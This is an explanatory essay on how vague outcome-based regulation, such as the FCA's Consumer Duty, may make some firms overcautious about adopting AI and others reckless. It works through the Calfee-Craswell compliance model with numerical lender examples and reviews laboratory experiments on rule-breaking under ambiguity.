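# How unclear regulation affects AI adoption: overcaution, reckless uptake and the tools meant to reduce both

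## What is a vague outcome-based standard?

A vague outcome-based standard is a legal requirement that names a result or a quality of conduct and leaves a regulator or court to decide later what satisfied it. Typical wordings are "good outcomes", "reasonable steps" and "competent representation". Such requirements apply to banks, hospitals and law firms whatever tools they use, including AI. An adopter is an organisation or professional that uses an AI system in its work, as distinct from the company that builds the system. Adopters often have to guess what a regulator or court will later decide the law required.

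Overcaution, which economists call overcompliance, occurs when adopters guess that the law demands a great deal and, for fear of liability, avoid or delay uses of AI whose benefits exceed their harms. Reckless uptake occurs when adopters guess that the law allows almost anything and use AI with less checking or control than its risks warrant. Economists call the general case undercompliance. The same vague wording might increase both at once, making adopters' behavior diverge. This possibility, the split, is a hypothesis, and several more ordinary explanations would produce much the same pattern.

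The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British banks, lenders and other financial firms, chose this kind of wording deliberately. It describes its approach as principles-based and focused on outcomes, and it plans no extra regulations for AI. In December 2025 its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, explained that the technology changes "every three to six months", according to *AI regulation in financial services*, a briefing by the law firm BCLP. The main duty on firms that serve the public, which the FCA calls the Consumer Duty, is a single sentence, quoted by the compliance company Global Relay: "A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers."

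### Before or after people act

The usual way to sort legal requirements comes from the legal economist Louis Kaplow, whose *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. With a rule, such as a ban on driving above 30 miles an hour, the lawmaker decides the content before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, a court or regulator decides it after people have acted. A judge would then decide whether 45 was reasonable on a particular road in the rain.

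Under either a rule or a standard, somebody has to work out the right speed. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work to apply, because each driver must predict what a judge will think and the judge must decide afresh for every driver who ends up in court. A rule is therefore worth writing when the same question comes up thousands of times and the answer doesn't become outdated. Rathi worries that answers about AI will become outdated.

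Kaplow also predicted that where people can find out what a rule requires more easily than they can interpret a standard, their conduct is more likely to match the content of the rule. So we should expect conduct to stray further under a standard. The claim that vague standards lead to both overcaution and reckless uptake is stronger, because it says that conduct strays in both directions.

Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) returns to the distinction between when a law's content is set and how detailed it is. One speed limit for every road in the country is a crude rule and a tax code is an elaborate one, but the content of both is set in advance. A firm that complains of vague law may want more detail or may want to know sooner what the law requires, and the second complaint is the one that matters here. Official labels don't reliably show whether a provision is a rule or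 a standard. The FCA's handbook puts an R, for rule, beside the requirement that lenders treat customers in arrears "with forbearance and due consideration", which is a standard in Kaplow's sense.

### A method or a result

Lawmakers also choose whether to prescribe a method or a result. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, give an example from cars. A regulator can require every new car to carry a specific type of catalytic converter, the device that makes exhaust less toxic, or it can set an emissions limit and let manufacturers decide how to meet it. The Mercatus Center, the research centre that published the paper, points out that a manufacturer that fits the required converter can be confident that it has complied. A manufacturer facing the emissions limit can be fairly confident too, because the limit, although outcome-based,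 is precise enough to check by measuring the car's emissions on a test bench.

Other results are much harder to check. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), a summary of a workshop of American regulators and academics, gives two ways of making a railway control the plants beside its track. One requires vegetation to stay at least three feet away. The other requires that it not "become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility". A crew can check the first with a tape measure, while the second depends on an inspector's judgement of a particular bush. An even vaguer instruction is "Be safe", which one of the four people who wrote the cars example often heard in the halls of the American aviation regulator.

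These are points on a scale, and even a numerical limit leaves some doubt about compliance. According to an account that Montgomery and colleagues quote, the US environmental regulator added so many testing requirements to its limits on nitrogen oxides from engines that manufacturers now employ teams of engineers to follow them. The regulator can still threaten to withhold a certificate when a manufacturer's experts think the engine passed.

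A vague standard can also cover problems that a more specific one misses. New Zealand once regulated buildings by result, requiring durability and stability but leaving out weatherproofing. Builders met the code with cheaper materials that let in the rain, and as many as tens of thousands of homes rotted, according to *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, an essay by Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review. A duty to deliver good outcomes would have covered this, because nobody could argue that a rotting house was a good outcome. The drawback is that no one can list in advance everything such a broad duty requires.

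Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of requirement. The table has invented examples for a lender that wants an AI system to deal with customers who are behind on their loans.

| | Content fixed before anyone acts | Content decided afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Method or conduct | A trained employee must approve every repayment plan that the system proposes. | Lenders must keep suitable control of automated systems. |
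| Result | No plan may leave a customer less than £60 a week after essential bills. | Customers must receive good outcomes. |

Only the right-hand column matters here. A lender subject to the £60 floor has to meet an outcome-based requirement, but it has very little to guess about.

### Three things the lender does not know

The example is realistic, since PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI* lists "supporting debt resolution" among the uses that firms were testing with the FCA in December 2025. Suppose the lender's system would message customers in arrears, ask about their income and offer a repayment plan. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the Consumer Duty covers AI that manages servicing or writes to customers, so the lender can't treat the system as outside the law. As well as forbearance, the FCA requires "clear, effective and appropriate" policies for arrears. Mortgage lenders must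 also review theirs at "appropriate intervals", which the FCA (2024) did not define in months.

The lender does not know whether a plan that a machine drew up counts as due consideration, or whether a person must read it before the customer does. This is a case of legal uncertainty, where a firm does not know where a regulator or court will draw the line between lawful and unlawful conduct. FCA's *PRIN 2A.7 General*, the handbook page on interpreting the Consumer Duty, offers as a benchmark what one could reasonably expect of a prudent firm carrying on the same activity with the same product. That benchmark probably works well for activities that hundreds of firms have carried on for years, but the first lenders to use an AI system to handle arrears have hardly anyone to compare themselves with. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis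 by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes firms that welcomed the FCA's refusal to write AI-specific regulation and then struggled to apply the existing framework to untested situations.

Enforcement uncertainty is a different matter: not knowing whether anyone will detect or punish a breach. A lender could be certain that its system breaks the law and still have no idea whether that will ever cost it anything. British firms have had mixed signals on this. In December 2025 Rathi committed the FCA to stepping in only for "egregious failures that are not dealt with". By October 2026 lawyers were warning of a crackdown on AI failings that the FCA had detected at more than 200 companies, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. (Lawyers who advise on compliance have some interest in issuing such warnings.)

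The system itself can also make mistakes. It may miss a customer's hint that they are seriously ill, or agree to a plan the customer cannot keep. Clarifying the law would not remove this risk, and the lender with the £60 floor faces all of it. Testing reduces the risk, but even exhaustive testing would not tell a lender whether the law requires a human in the conversation. Covington's *UK Financial Services Regulators' Approach to Artificial Intelligence in 2026* (2026) reports related doubts among industry participants about what a "human-in-the-loop" can meaningfully do as AI systems make more of the decisions.

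In practice people conflate the three. A manager who says the firm is holding off "because the regulation is unclear" may mean any of them, or may be citing regulation to avoid admitting that the system doesn't work yet.

### Stating the split so that it can fail

Suppose staff should read 20% of an AI system's conversations, and ten lenders do so because a rule requires it. The regulator then replaces the rule with a duty of "adequate oversight". Five lenders cut back to 2% and five go up to 38%. The average is still 20%, so a study that compares averages would find no effect, even though every lender now checks the wrong amount. If all ten had gone up to 38%, the average would have nearly doubled and all of them would have been overcautious.

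The hypothesis is that under a vaguer standard, adopters vary more in how much AI they use and how carefully they control it, with more of them at both extremes. A change in the average is not evidence for or against this. A wider spread is not enough either if it comes from only one end, for example if a few lenders become very cautious and the rest carry on as before.

Several findings would count against it:

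- Adopters under a vague standard are no more spread out than similar adopters under a precise one.
- Vagueness moves nearly everyone the same way.
- The spread was just as wide before the standard became vague, or before the technology arrived.
- A regulator clarifies the standard, adopters understand the clarification, and they stay as far apart as they were.

The effect of a vague standard is hard to measure, because outcome-based law is partly meant to let firms choose different methods. A lender whose staff read transcripts may run the same risk as one that relies on automatic alerts. The effect would show up as differences in how much care firms take relative to their risk, but outsiders can rarely see either the care or the risk. A lender that keeps AI out of arrears work altogether might be overcautious, or it might have rightly judged that its system is bad.

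Britain has recently produced something like a natural test of whether vague wording makes lenders' approaches differ. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* reports that in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA for practical guidance on how existing consumer protection and accountability requirements apply to AI. On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice. If vague wording was causing the differences, lenders' approaches should now become more similar. But Latham & Watkins, in an analysis published by LawFuel, expects supervisors to examine firms' AI more closely at the same time, so lenders could converge because they understand the duty better or because they are more afraid of breaching it.

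Bennear and Coglianese wrote in The Regulatory Review that they knew of no systematic comparison between uniform requirements to reach a result and requirements to use a set method for the same problem. Some years later, in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still considered the reasons for favouring outcome-based requirements "largely theoretical and conjectural".

### Other causes of the same pattern

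If a survey finds that some lenders avoid AI and others use it with hardly any checks, at least five factors other than vague law could explain this.

- Cost. AI systems cost money, and so does checking them. One small lender stays out, and another buys a cheap tool and skips the checks.
- Skills. A firm with nobody able to evaluate a model may refuse to use one, or may use one without evaluating it.
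- Poor technology. If the system handles distressed customers badly, the firms that stay away are being sensible, and those that press on may not have noticed.
- Weak enforcement. Some firms know perfectly well where the line is and cross it because they expect no consequences.
- Differences that existed before. Firms differ in size, customers, appetite for risk and the expense of complying with anything, and they differed in these ways before they had AI.

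All five would still operate if the law were precise, which is the best way to tell them apart from vagueness, but two of them overlap with it. Coglianese and Nash observe that requirements to reach a result can be a heavy burden for small firms, which must work out how to comply and might prefer instructions. The money a lender spends finding out what the law requires is therefore an effect of the standard, while the price of the software is not. Vagueness may also act on existing differences between firms, because a precise rule holds a timid lender and a bold one to the same conduct, while a vague standard lets each follow its temperament. So a gap between firms is weak evidence of an effect of vagueness unless it widens as the standard gets vaguer.

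### Three tools

Lawmakers and regulators can reduce doubt about a vague standard without replacing it. A safe harbour protects against some or all liability for anyone who takes specified steps. In a no-action letter, a regulator tells one applicant that the regulator's staff do not intend to act against a described activity. A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. The FCA's AI Lab, launched in October 2024, includes a Supercharged Sandbox and a scheme called AI Live Testing.

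## Why might one vague standard make some adopters too careful and others careless?

The usual explanation for why one vague rule might push two lenders in opposite directions is about forty years old and has nothing to do with AI. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) found that a profit-seeking firm facing a vague standard may do too much or too little to comply, depending on which of two incentives is stronger.

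### The firm's problem

Calfee and Craswell's example is a railway whose trains throw sparks into the neighbouring fields. The lender with an AI system for customers in arrears has much the same problem. The variable x measures how riskily the lender uses AI. At x = 0 the lender uses none, and as x rises the system handles more customers while staff read fewer of its messages. The model has four more quantities.

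- B(x) is the lender's benefit. It rises with x, but each step adds less than the one before.
- L(x) is the expected harm to customers. It also rises with x, and each step adds more.
- z is the legal line, the riskiest conduct that a court or regulator will accept. The lender has to choose x before it learns z.
- F(x) is the chance that z turns out to be lower than x, which puts the lender on the wrong side of the line.

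A lender on the wrong side pays for all the harm, L(x), and a lender on the right side pays nothing. Its expected payoff is therefore

P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x).

The best x for society is where one more step of risk adds as much benefit as harm, or B' = L', where the prime means the rate at which a quantity rises with x. If the lender knew the line was exactly there, it would go up to the line and stop, because one step further would make it pay all of L(x) instead of nothing.

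Now suppose the lender doesn't know where the line is. It starts at the best x and considers taking slightly more risk. Its benefit rises by B'. Its expected bill rises too, because there is more harm to pay for (FL') and because it is more likely to have to pay (F'L). The net gain is B' − FL' − F'L. At the best x, B' equals L', so this becomes

[1 − F]L' − F'L.

A positive result means the lender gains by taking more risk and takes too much, while a negative result means it gains by holding back and becomes overcautious.

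The term [1 − F]L' is the extra harm from taking more risk, multiplied by the chance that the standard turns out to be lenient. In that case, customers bear the harm and the lender pays nothing. F'L is what the lender gains by taking slightly less risk, which makes it slightly less likely to have to pay for all the harm. That gain may justify the expense even if the extra care does customers little good. For example, a lender might have a second employee reread every message mainly because it would look good to an inspector. Calfee and Craswell thought that earlier models of deterrence had missed this incentive because they assumed the chance of punishment depended on the amount of enforcement, not on how badly the offender behaved.

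In Calfee and Craswell's model, a firm can be overcautious even if its expectation of the legal standard is correct on average. The legal scholar Richard Posner had suggested that errors about the standard change behaviour only if they are biased in one direction. Calfee and Craswell also found that carelessness is most likely where the best level of risk is close to zero, because being careful then saves a firm little in liability. This is a concern for uses of AI where hardly any error is tolerable.

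### One lender, with numbers

As a made-up example, let B = 20x − x² and L = x², both in thousands of pounds. The best x is 5, where another step adds 10 to the benefit and 10 to the harm. Suppose the lender also thinks the line is most likely at 5, and its doubt follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. If s is 1, the lender is about two-thirds sure that the line lies between 4 and 6.

A lender that is certain somebody will pursue it if it crosses the line has two opposing incentives. When s is 1, at the best x, the chance of escaping liability gives it an incentive of 0.5 × 10 = 5 to take more risk, while the chance to make liability less likely gives it an incentive of about 0.4 × 25 = 10 to take less. It is therefore too cautious and chooses an x of about 4.6. When s is 3, the chance of liability changes much more slowly with x, so the incentive to take less risk falls to 3.3. The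 incentive to take more is still 5, so the lender takes too much risk and chooses about 5.3. When s is about 2, the two incentives happen to cancel and the lender chooses the best x.

The result for s = 3 is suspicious because, with doubt that wide, a lender that used no AI at all would still have a 5% chance of violating a standard about AI. That is a reason to question the explanation that a little vagueness makes firms cautious, a lot makes them careless, and firms split because they see different amounts of it.

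Alex Raskolnikov, a tax law professor at Columbia, made this complaint about the original simulations and reran them in *Probabilistic Compliance* (2017). In one, the best level of risk was 500. People chose 407 when the standard deviation was 100, 500 when it was 400 and 529 when it was 500. So recklessness began only when the law was so uncertain that someone who took no risk had more than a one-in-ten chance of breaking it. Raskolnikov found that almost all the recklessness in the older results came from implausibly vague law. The made-up lender fits this pattern, since it always errs on the side of caution when s is below 2.

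### Two ways to measure compliance

Raskolnikov's larger disagreement with Calfee and Craswell is over how to measure compliance. They compare what a firm does with what would be best for society. Raskolnikov replies that for many laws nobody knows what would be best. This seems right for AI, since there is no theory of how many staff should read a chatbot's conversations. Raskolnikov instead measures compliance by the chance that a court or regulator would uphold what the firm did.

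On this measure, the effect of clearer law is mostly unambiguous. In Calfee and Craswell's forty scenarios with symmetrical doubt, clearer law made firms more likely to comply, except in parts of nine scenarios, where the doubt was again implausibly wide. Raskolnikov found the same pattern with three other shapes of distribution, though he notes that simulations are not a proof.

The two measures can give very different results for the same lender. By Calfee and Craswell's measure, the lender is about equally wrong at s = 1, where it is 0.4 below the best x, and at s = 3, where it is 0.3 above. By Raskolnikov's measure, it has a 66% chance of being lawful in one case and a 46% chance in the other.

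Regulators who keep the law vague because they believe it frightens firms into behaving can be misled if they look only at how much effort firms make. In one of Raskolnikov's simulations, firms made slightly more effort when the law was moderately vague than when it was nearly clear (0.60 against 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the chance that their effort was enough was lower (84% against 98%).

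Raskolnikov's yardstick is much less useful for finding overcaution. A lender that refuses to use AI in dealing with customers is almost certainly acting lawfully, so it gets the best possible score, however much its customers lose by the refusal. Calling that lender overcautious requires at least a rough estimate of the benefits and harms, which Raskolnikov wanted to avoid.

### Where carelessness comes from

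If realistic levels of vagueness mostly make firms cautious, something else must explain why some are careless. One possibility is how courts calculate what a violator owes.

*Legal Error*, an encyclopedia entry by Schwartz (1998), retells the legal scholar Marcel Kahan's example of a fence that protects passers-by from cricket balls. The best height is ten feet, but the court mistakenly thinks it is eleven. If the owner of a ten-foot fence has to pay for every injury, adding a foot may be worth the money. If the owner pays only for injuries that an eleven-foot fence would have prevented, the extra foot costs more than it saves, so the owner leaves the fence at ten feet.

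Calfee and Craswell also reach this result. When violators pay only for the extra harm they caused, a firm just over the line owes almost nothing, so it saves almost nothing by staying under the line and F'L drops out. The remaining term, [1 − F]L', is never negative, so the model predicts undercompliance and no overcompliance. The lender with s = 1 would choose about 5.7 instead of 4.6.

Schwartz thought that courts probably hold defendants liable for only the extra harm when it is easy to identify, as with the fence, and for all the harm when it is not, as with a speeding driver who might have hit the pedestrian anyway. Using AI in arrears work looks more like the driver's case, because a customer who fell further behind on a plan drawn up by AI might have done the same on one drawn up by a person. The lender therefore has reason to fear liability for all the harm, so if it is careless,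 the cause is probably something else.

### Two lenders and one vague duty

Unequal enforcement is the more promising explanation. Suppose two lenders are equally unsure about the law (s = 1). The regulator is certain to pursue the first if it breaks the law. It rarely looks at the second, which has only a 40% chance of facing any action if it does the same, so the second lender's expected liability is 0.4 × F(x)L(x). The table shows the level of risk each lender would choose, where the best level is still 5.

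| What both lenders know about the line | Certain pursuit | 40% chance of pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It is probably near 5 (s = 1) | 4.6 | 6.45 |
| It is very roughly 5 (s = 3) | 5.3 | 6.9 |

Both lenders choose 5 when the line is clear, even though enforcement differs between them. When the line is vague but enforcement is equal, both are slightly overcautious. One lender becomes too careful and the other reckless only when the line is vague and enforcement is unequal. Their average, about 5.5, would look like mild laxity.

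The clear line only just deters the second lender, which gets a benefit of 75 by staying at 5 and can expect at most 71.4 from crossing. If its chance of facing action fell below one in three, it would cross even a clear line and go to 7.5 or beyond. Clarifying the law would therefore not change the behaviour of firms that hardly anyone checks.

The incentives are also weak. The second lender would lose less than 1% of its expected profit by cutting its risk from 6.45 to 5.5, so a conscientious manager or a nervous customer could easily lead it to do so. The arithmetic also treats doubt about the law and doubt about enforcement as interchangeable, but Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, found in surveys of students that people comply less when the law is imprecise than when it is clear but weakly enforced.

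A regulator that noticed the second lender might hint that it will be stricter. Suppose both lenders now expect the line to be at 4.8. The first cuts its risk to about 4.5, but the second raises its risk to about 6.9, which widens the gap between them. The second was already likely to lose any case against it, and now that the line is further below its risk level, a small cut in risk would protect it even less. Calfee and Craswell warned that a slightly tighter standard could have the perverse effect of increasing risk.

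Adjusting the penalty has a different drawback, which is that no single penalty would bring both lenders to 5. A court would have to charge the first lender only two-thirds of the harm it caused and the second about 1.7 times the harm. The textbook remedy for weak enforcement is to divide the penalty by the chance of catching the offender, which here means charging 2.5 times the harm. The second lender would then behave like the first, and both would be overcautious at 4.6. Raskolnikov argues that penalties should make up for imperfect detection in this way but not for vague law, because a penalty that did both would turn a standard into a ban. A safe harbour instead makes part of the line certain.

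### When regulators go after the worst cases

The 40% in the example stays the same however badly the lender behaves, but real regulators tend to pick out the worst offenders. The FCA, for example, has committed to step in only for "egregious failures", and a securities regulator prefers to pursue a company that overstated its earnings by 30% over one that overstated them by 10%.

In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), Baker and Raskolnikov call enforcement targeted when the chance of punishment rises with how far someone falls short of the standard. In their example, a cattle feedlot must avoid being a "significant" polluter and has to decide how much of its waste to capture. The chance of punishment equals the shortfall, so a feedlot that captures 60% when the regulator decides it should have captured 70% has a 10% chance of being punished.

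Suppose the feedlot captures 60% and thinks the regulator is equally likely to demand 30% or 70%. Its average chance of punishment is 5%. If the law becomes vaguer, so that the regulator is equally likely to demand 10% or 90%, the chance rises to 15%. The average demand is 50% in both cases, but the feedlot gains nothing from beating a lenient standard by a wider margin, while missing a strict one by more makes punishment more likely. Vaguer law therefore costs the feedlot money even if it is indifferent to risk. In Calfee and Craswell's setup, where a near miss and a flagrant breach are equally likely to lead to action, vaguer law might cost the feedlot money or save it some.

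Baker and Raskolnikov get the same result if penalties, instead of the chance of enforcement, grow with the size of the breach. Uncertainty about how often regulators inspect is harmless by comparison, because a firm with an equal chance of a high or low inspection rate expects the same penalties as one that knows it will face the average rate.

Their paper is about how well off firms are, but its equations also imply that a vague standard can push firms in opposite directions. A firm keeps adding care until the next step costs as much as the penalty multiplied by the chance that the standard is still higher than the firm's level of care. Suppose doubt about the standard widens evenly on both sides. That chance rises for a firm already doing more than the expected standard, so it adds care, and falls for a firm doing less, so it cuts back. Firms that differed a little to begin with would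 move further apart, even though the regulator treated them all alike.

The evidence offered for targeted enforcement is thin. According to Columbia Law School's *Companies Dislike Uncertainty, Now We Know Why*, three-quarters of executives in a survey across 35 countries would have accepted higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance, up from 53% a year earlier. Baker and Raskolnikov's model predicts that answer, but so does the simpler idea that executives dislike risk, and it costs nothing to tell a surveyor that one would pay more tax. (For firms that need a cautious regulator's approval before they act, the model has the opposite result, and vaguer law helps them.)

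### Which differences between adopters matter

Calfee and Craswell assumed that all firms are identical and neutral about risk, meaning that a firm cares only about its average payoff. AI adopters are not neutral about risk, and they differ in supervision and in other ways.

Some adopters have more to lose than others. Suppose a third lender, certain to be pursued, has total assets of 30. If it ignored the law and took every profitable risk (x = 10), it would earn 100 and lose all 30, leaving 70. With a clear line at 5, it complies, because complying leaves it with 75. With a vague line, even a careful lender may have to pay, so being careful is worth only about 64 and the third lender takes every profitable risk instead. It faces the same supervision and the same doubt as the first lender, and vagueness alone has moved it from full compliance to the highest risk it could want. A lender that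 would lose a licence worth 20 on top of paying for the harm becomes too careful, choosing about 4.1.

Personal liability works like the licence. Calfee and Craswell show in an appendix that firms which dislike risk are more inclined to overcomply when violators pay for all the harm. Economists usually assume that large companies don't mind risk, because their shareholders can spread their money over many companies. A doctor, a solicitor or a manager who would be personally answerable for an AI system can't spread a career in that way. Baker and Raskolnikov note that managers may impose their own caution on the firm. It is hard to say how much this matters under vague law. Raskolnikov thinks research on the question has barely begun.

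Checking also costs some firms more than others. In *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) model firms that differ only in their cost of care. Under a known standard, most firms do exactly what it requires, and only those with very high costs (more than four times the average, in the main example) fail to comply. Under a vague standard, firms with low costs take more care than the expected standard and those with high costs take less, even though all face the same chance of enforcement.

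A second proposed mechanism is that people who don't know what the law considers reasonable may guess from their own circumstances. A bank with a team of model testers will tend to assume that testing is normal and that the law expects it, while a broker with three staff will assume that the law can't expect it. Both are reasoning sensibly from what they know, but their levels of care end up further apart.

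Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci argue that a firm should take less care if care costs it far more than it costs other firms, and that a vague standard achieves this without separate rules for each firm. In their example, moderate vagueness brought the total cost of accidents and precautions almost down to the ideal, while slight vagueness and extreme vagueness both raised it. So a spread in behaviour could be a sign that the law is working. The argument is weaker for AI than for driving, because their model assumes that two firms taking the same care are equally dangerous. A clinic that cannot afford to evaluate a diagnostic tool may also be the least likely to notice when the tool goes wrong.

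Raskolnikov, drawing on his own years as a lawyer, doubts that legal advice stays accurate, so it may not narrow the gap between careful and careless adopters. Lawyers who discuss a vague term with each other settle on a common reading and grow more confident in it, although the law has not changed. Clients also press for the most favorable reading their lawyers will approve. Suppose a company must transfer "substantially all" of its assets to get a tax benefit, and lawyers decide that 80% will probably do. If the authorities don't object to the first few deals, lawyers start to treat 80% as safe and something lower as probably fine. In one deliberately extreme simulation, this drift cut the chance that a client's position was lawful from 91% to 19%. If the same happened with AI, well-advised firms would grow bolder over time, while firms without lawyers would be no bolder than before. Raskolnikov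 suggests that the regulator either clarify the standard or remind everyone that it is still vague.

The last difference is whether an adopter gains by waiting. A lender might be considering spending £1 million, which it could never recover, on building an AI system before the regulator decides next year whether such systems are acceptable. The system will be worth £3 million if the regulator approves and nothing if it doesn't. At even odds, building now is worth £0.5 million on average. Waiting is worth £0.85 million, even if a year's delay reduces the system's value by £0.3 million, because the lender then builds only if the regulator approves. A second lender with the same prospects, but a rented tool that costs £20,000 to set up, does better by starting at once, with an expected £1.48 million against £1.34 million for waiting. Both lenders are neutral about risk and agree on the odds,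 but only the second adopts before the regulator decides.

Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and See*, models this for tax policy. Firms stop investing until they know what the tax will be, then carry out the postponed projects in a burst. In lecture slides, Stokey (2013) limits the argument to projects that a rival cannot seize in the meantime and to investors who expect an answer reasonably soon. A lender that expects the law to stay vague indefinitely has nothing to wait for. Some British lenders that held back before the FCA published its examples in October 2026 may have been waiting for an answer. If so, and if the examples answered their questions, their use of AI should rise quickly in the months afterwards.

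## What happens in experiments when a rule is vague?

*Behavior Under Vague Standards* (Hoeppner and Lyhs, 2016) tested Calfee and Craswell's model in a laboratory. Participants chose how far to go with an activity, and a threshold stood in for the legal standard. Hoeppner and Lyhs then made the threshold more variable, so participants found it harder to guess where it would fall.

People were too cautious when the threshold varied slightly and went too far when it varied a lot. The made-up lender also went from too cautious to reckless as its doubt grew, but in the laboratory people were too cautious only when the variation was small. The experiment can't show whether Raskolnikov is right that only implausibly vague law makes people reckless, because nobody knows how much variation in a laboratory threshold matches the vagueness of a duty to deliver "good outcomes".

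In Hoeppner and Lyhs's experiment, compliant choices became steadily rarer as the threshold varied more, in line with Raskolnikov's simulations. They also report that even the smallest variation made individual choices so erratic that the standard no longer coordinated people's behavior.

### Wiggle room when nobody is punished

*Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023) tests the effect of vagueness by itself, without penalties. The study recruited 3,226 American online workers, and about half of them played a game in which they moved a circle past a red traffic light and over a finish line. Each started with 20 points, worth £1 in total, and lost a point every second. The researchers gave players one rule, to stay put until the green light came on after 12 seconds, and told them that nobody would punish them for breaking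 it. A player who ran the red light straight away kept about 90p, compared with 40p for one who waited for green.

With a plain red and green light, 58% of players waited for green. For other players, the light turned yellow after nine seconds and green after twelve, and only 39% waited for green. The share who ran the red light did not change, so the whole difference came from people who moved on yellow. They had already given up about 35p by waiting at the red light, then broke the rule to save the last 15p. Molleman and colleagues think that a yellow light gives people an excuse to take the money and still think well of themselves.

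The researchers also showed some players what an earlier player had done. With the plain light, compliance fell to 47% when that player had run the red light at once, and to 39% when they had moved after nine seconds. Seeing someone wait for green raised compliance only to 64%. A bad example and a yellow light together reduced compliance no further than either did alone, which suggests that the same people break the rule when given either excuse. Even in the condition with the lowest compliance, 31% of players waited for green.

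The remaining participants did not play but rated how socially appropriate each way of playing was, on a scale from 1 to 4. They earned £1 if their rating matched another person's, which gave them a reason to report what people in general would think. Moving at nine seconds scored 1.81 when the light was still red and 2.49 when it was yellow, almost exactly the middle of the scale. Moving on red was a clear breach, but people disagreed about moving on yellow. The participants also guessed how many players would comply. They guessed 55% for the plain light, which was close to the real figure. For the yellow light they guessed 48%, but only 39% complied, so they expected some players to exploit the ambiguity but underestimated how many would.

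If bank or hospital staff behave like this, vague instructions about AI would make employees less restrained and their coworkers less disapproving. Molleman and colleagues give using ChatGPT to help write an essay as an example of a grey area.

Unlike a vague legal standard, the game's rule was clear, since yellow is not green. The players who moved on yellow were probably bending a rule they understood, whereas a lender can honestly not know what the Consumer Duty requires. The game also gave players no reason to wait after the light turned green, so it could detect carelessness but not overcaution.

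*Determinants of Rule-Breaking in Adolescence* (Hoyer, Sijtsema and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result among 629 pupils aged 11 to 19 in Dutch schools, who played the game for tickets in a lottery for a €20 voucher. Rule-breaking rose from 59% with the plain light to 73% with the yellow one. The pupils broke the rule more often than the American adults, but the yellow light had a similar effect in both groups, raising rule-breaking by 14 percentage points among the pupils and 19 among the adults.

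Hoyer and colleagues also asked each pupil what they would do if 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 out of 100 others broke the rule. A little over half would follow it until enough others had stopped, and most of these would stop at 50 or 70. Adults depend less on each other, according to *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025), which classed 31% of them as conditional in this way. Even so, two groups with slightly different rates of rule-breaking at the start could end up with very different rates if enough people in one group pass their thresholds. In the same way, two hospitals with the same AI policy might end up with a few doctors skipping the checks in one and most skipping them in the other.

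### Unclear law and uncertain punishment

AI adopters face penalties, so experiments that include penalties resemble their situation more closely. Feldman and Teichman surveyed several hundred students in Israel and the United States, who said that unclear law would deter them less than weak enforcement. The students responded to versions of one hypothetical scenario, all with the same expected penalty. For example, a hypothetical lender that is certain to be pursued but has a 40% chance of being in the wrong faces the same expected penalty as one that is certainly in the wrong but has a 40% chance of being pursued.

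The students' answers suggest that the calculations for the hypothetical lenders overstate how careful vague law makes people. But the students only said what they would do, and each saw one version of the story. The surveys also didn't compare unclear law with clear law that the regulator always enforces.

Barnum and Nagin (2021), in *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, studied doubt about enforcement alone. They recruited 1,147 American drivers online and told them that the police had either cut or increased patrols. The drivers then watched three 15-second videos of a car doing 76, 82 or 86 mph where the limit was 70. After each video, they estimated the chance of a ticket, rated how sure they were of that estimate on a six-point scale, and gave the chance that they would drive that fast themselves.

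Drivers who were less sure of their estimate of the chance of a ticket were generally less willing to speed. Among those who put the chance at 18% or lower, each step towards "very unsure" went with a fall of 3.4 percentage points in the stated chance of speeding, or about 17 points across the whole scale. At higher estimates the link nearly disappeared, with Barnum and Nagin's coefficients implying a fall of roughly 0.9 points per step. They describe this as a reversal, in which doubt makes drivers bolder once they think a ticket is likely, but a reversal would require a rise.

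The experimenters varied the speed, the traffic and the news about patrols, but they did not directly vary how unsure drivers were. News about patrols changed drivers' estimates of their chance of getting a ticket but hardly changed how sure they were of those estimates. The link between doubt and caution is therefore a correlation, although it holds when each driver is compared only with himself or herself. Earlier findings are mixed. Barnum and Nagin cite a 1991 tax experiment by Casey and Scholz, in which vague information about audits reduced cheating when the chance of being caught was about 10% and increased it when the chance was about 90%. They also cite a 2016 study by Pickett and colleagues that found no deterrent effect of doubt.

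In a more recent experiment, *Ambiguity and enforcement*, Calford and DeAngelo (2022) paired participants as enforcer and driver, but described the roles as supervisor and worker so that participants' driving habits would not affect the game. The enforcer divided monitoring between two roads and could reveal either the division or only the total. The driver could speed on one of the roads or not at all. When the division was hidden, drivers avoided the uncertainty if the total was high and sought it out if the total was low. This conflicts with Barnum and Nagin's study, in which uncertainty deterred drivers most when they thought the risk was low.

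The two experiments differ in what was at stake, which may be part of the reason their results differ. Calford and DeAngelo's drivers earned points that depended on their choices, while Barnum and Nagin's answered questions about an imaginary journey. The safer conclusion for a regulator is that hiding how much it inspects will not reliably make firms careful. Given how the drivers in Calford and DeAngelo's experiment behaved, enforcers would have done best by always revealing the division, but they revealed it about 70% of the time.

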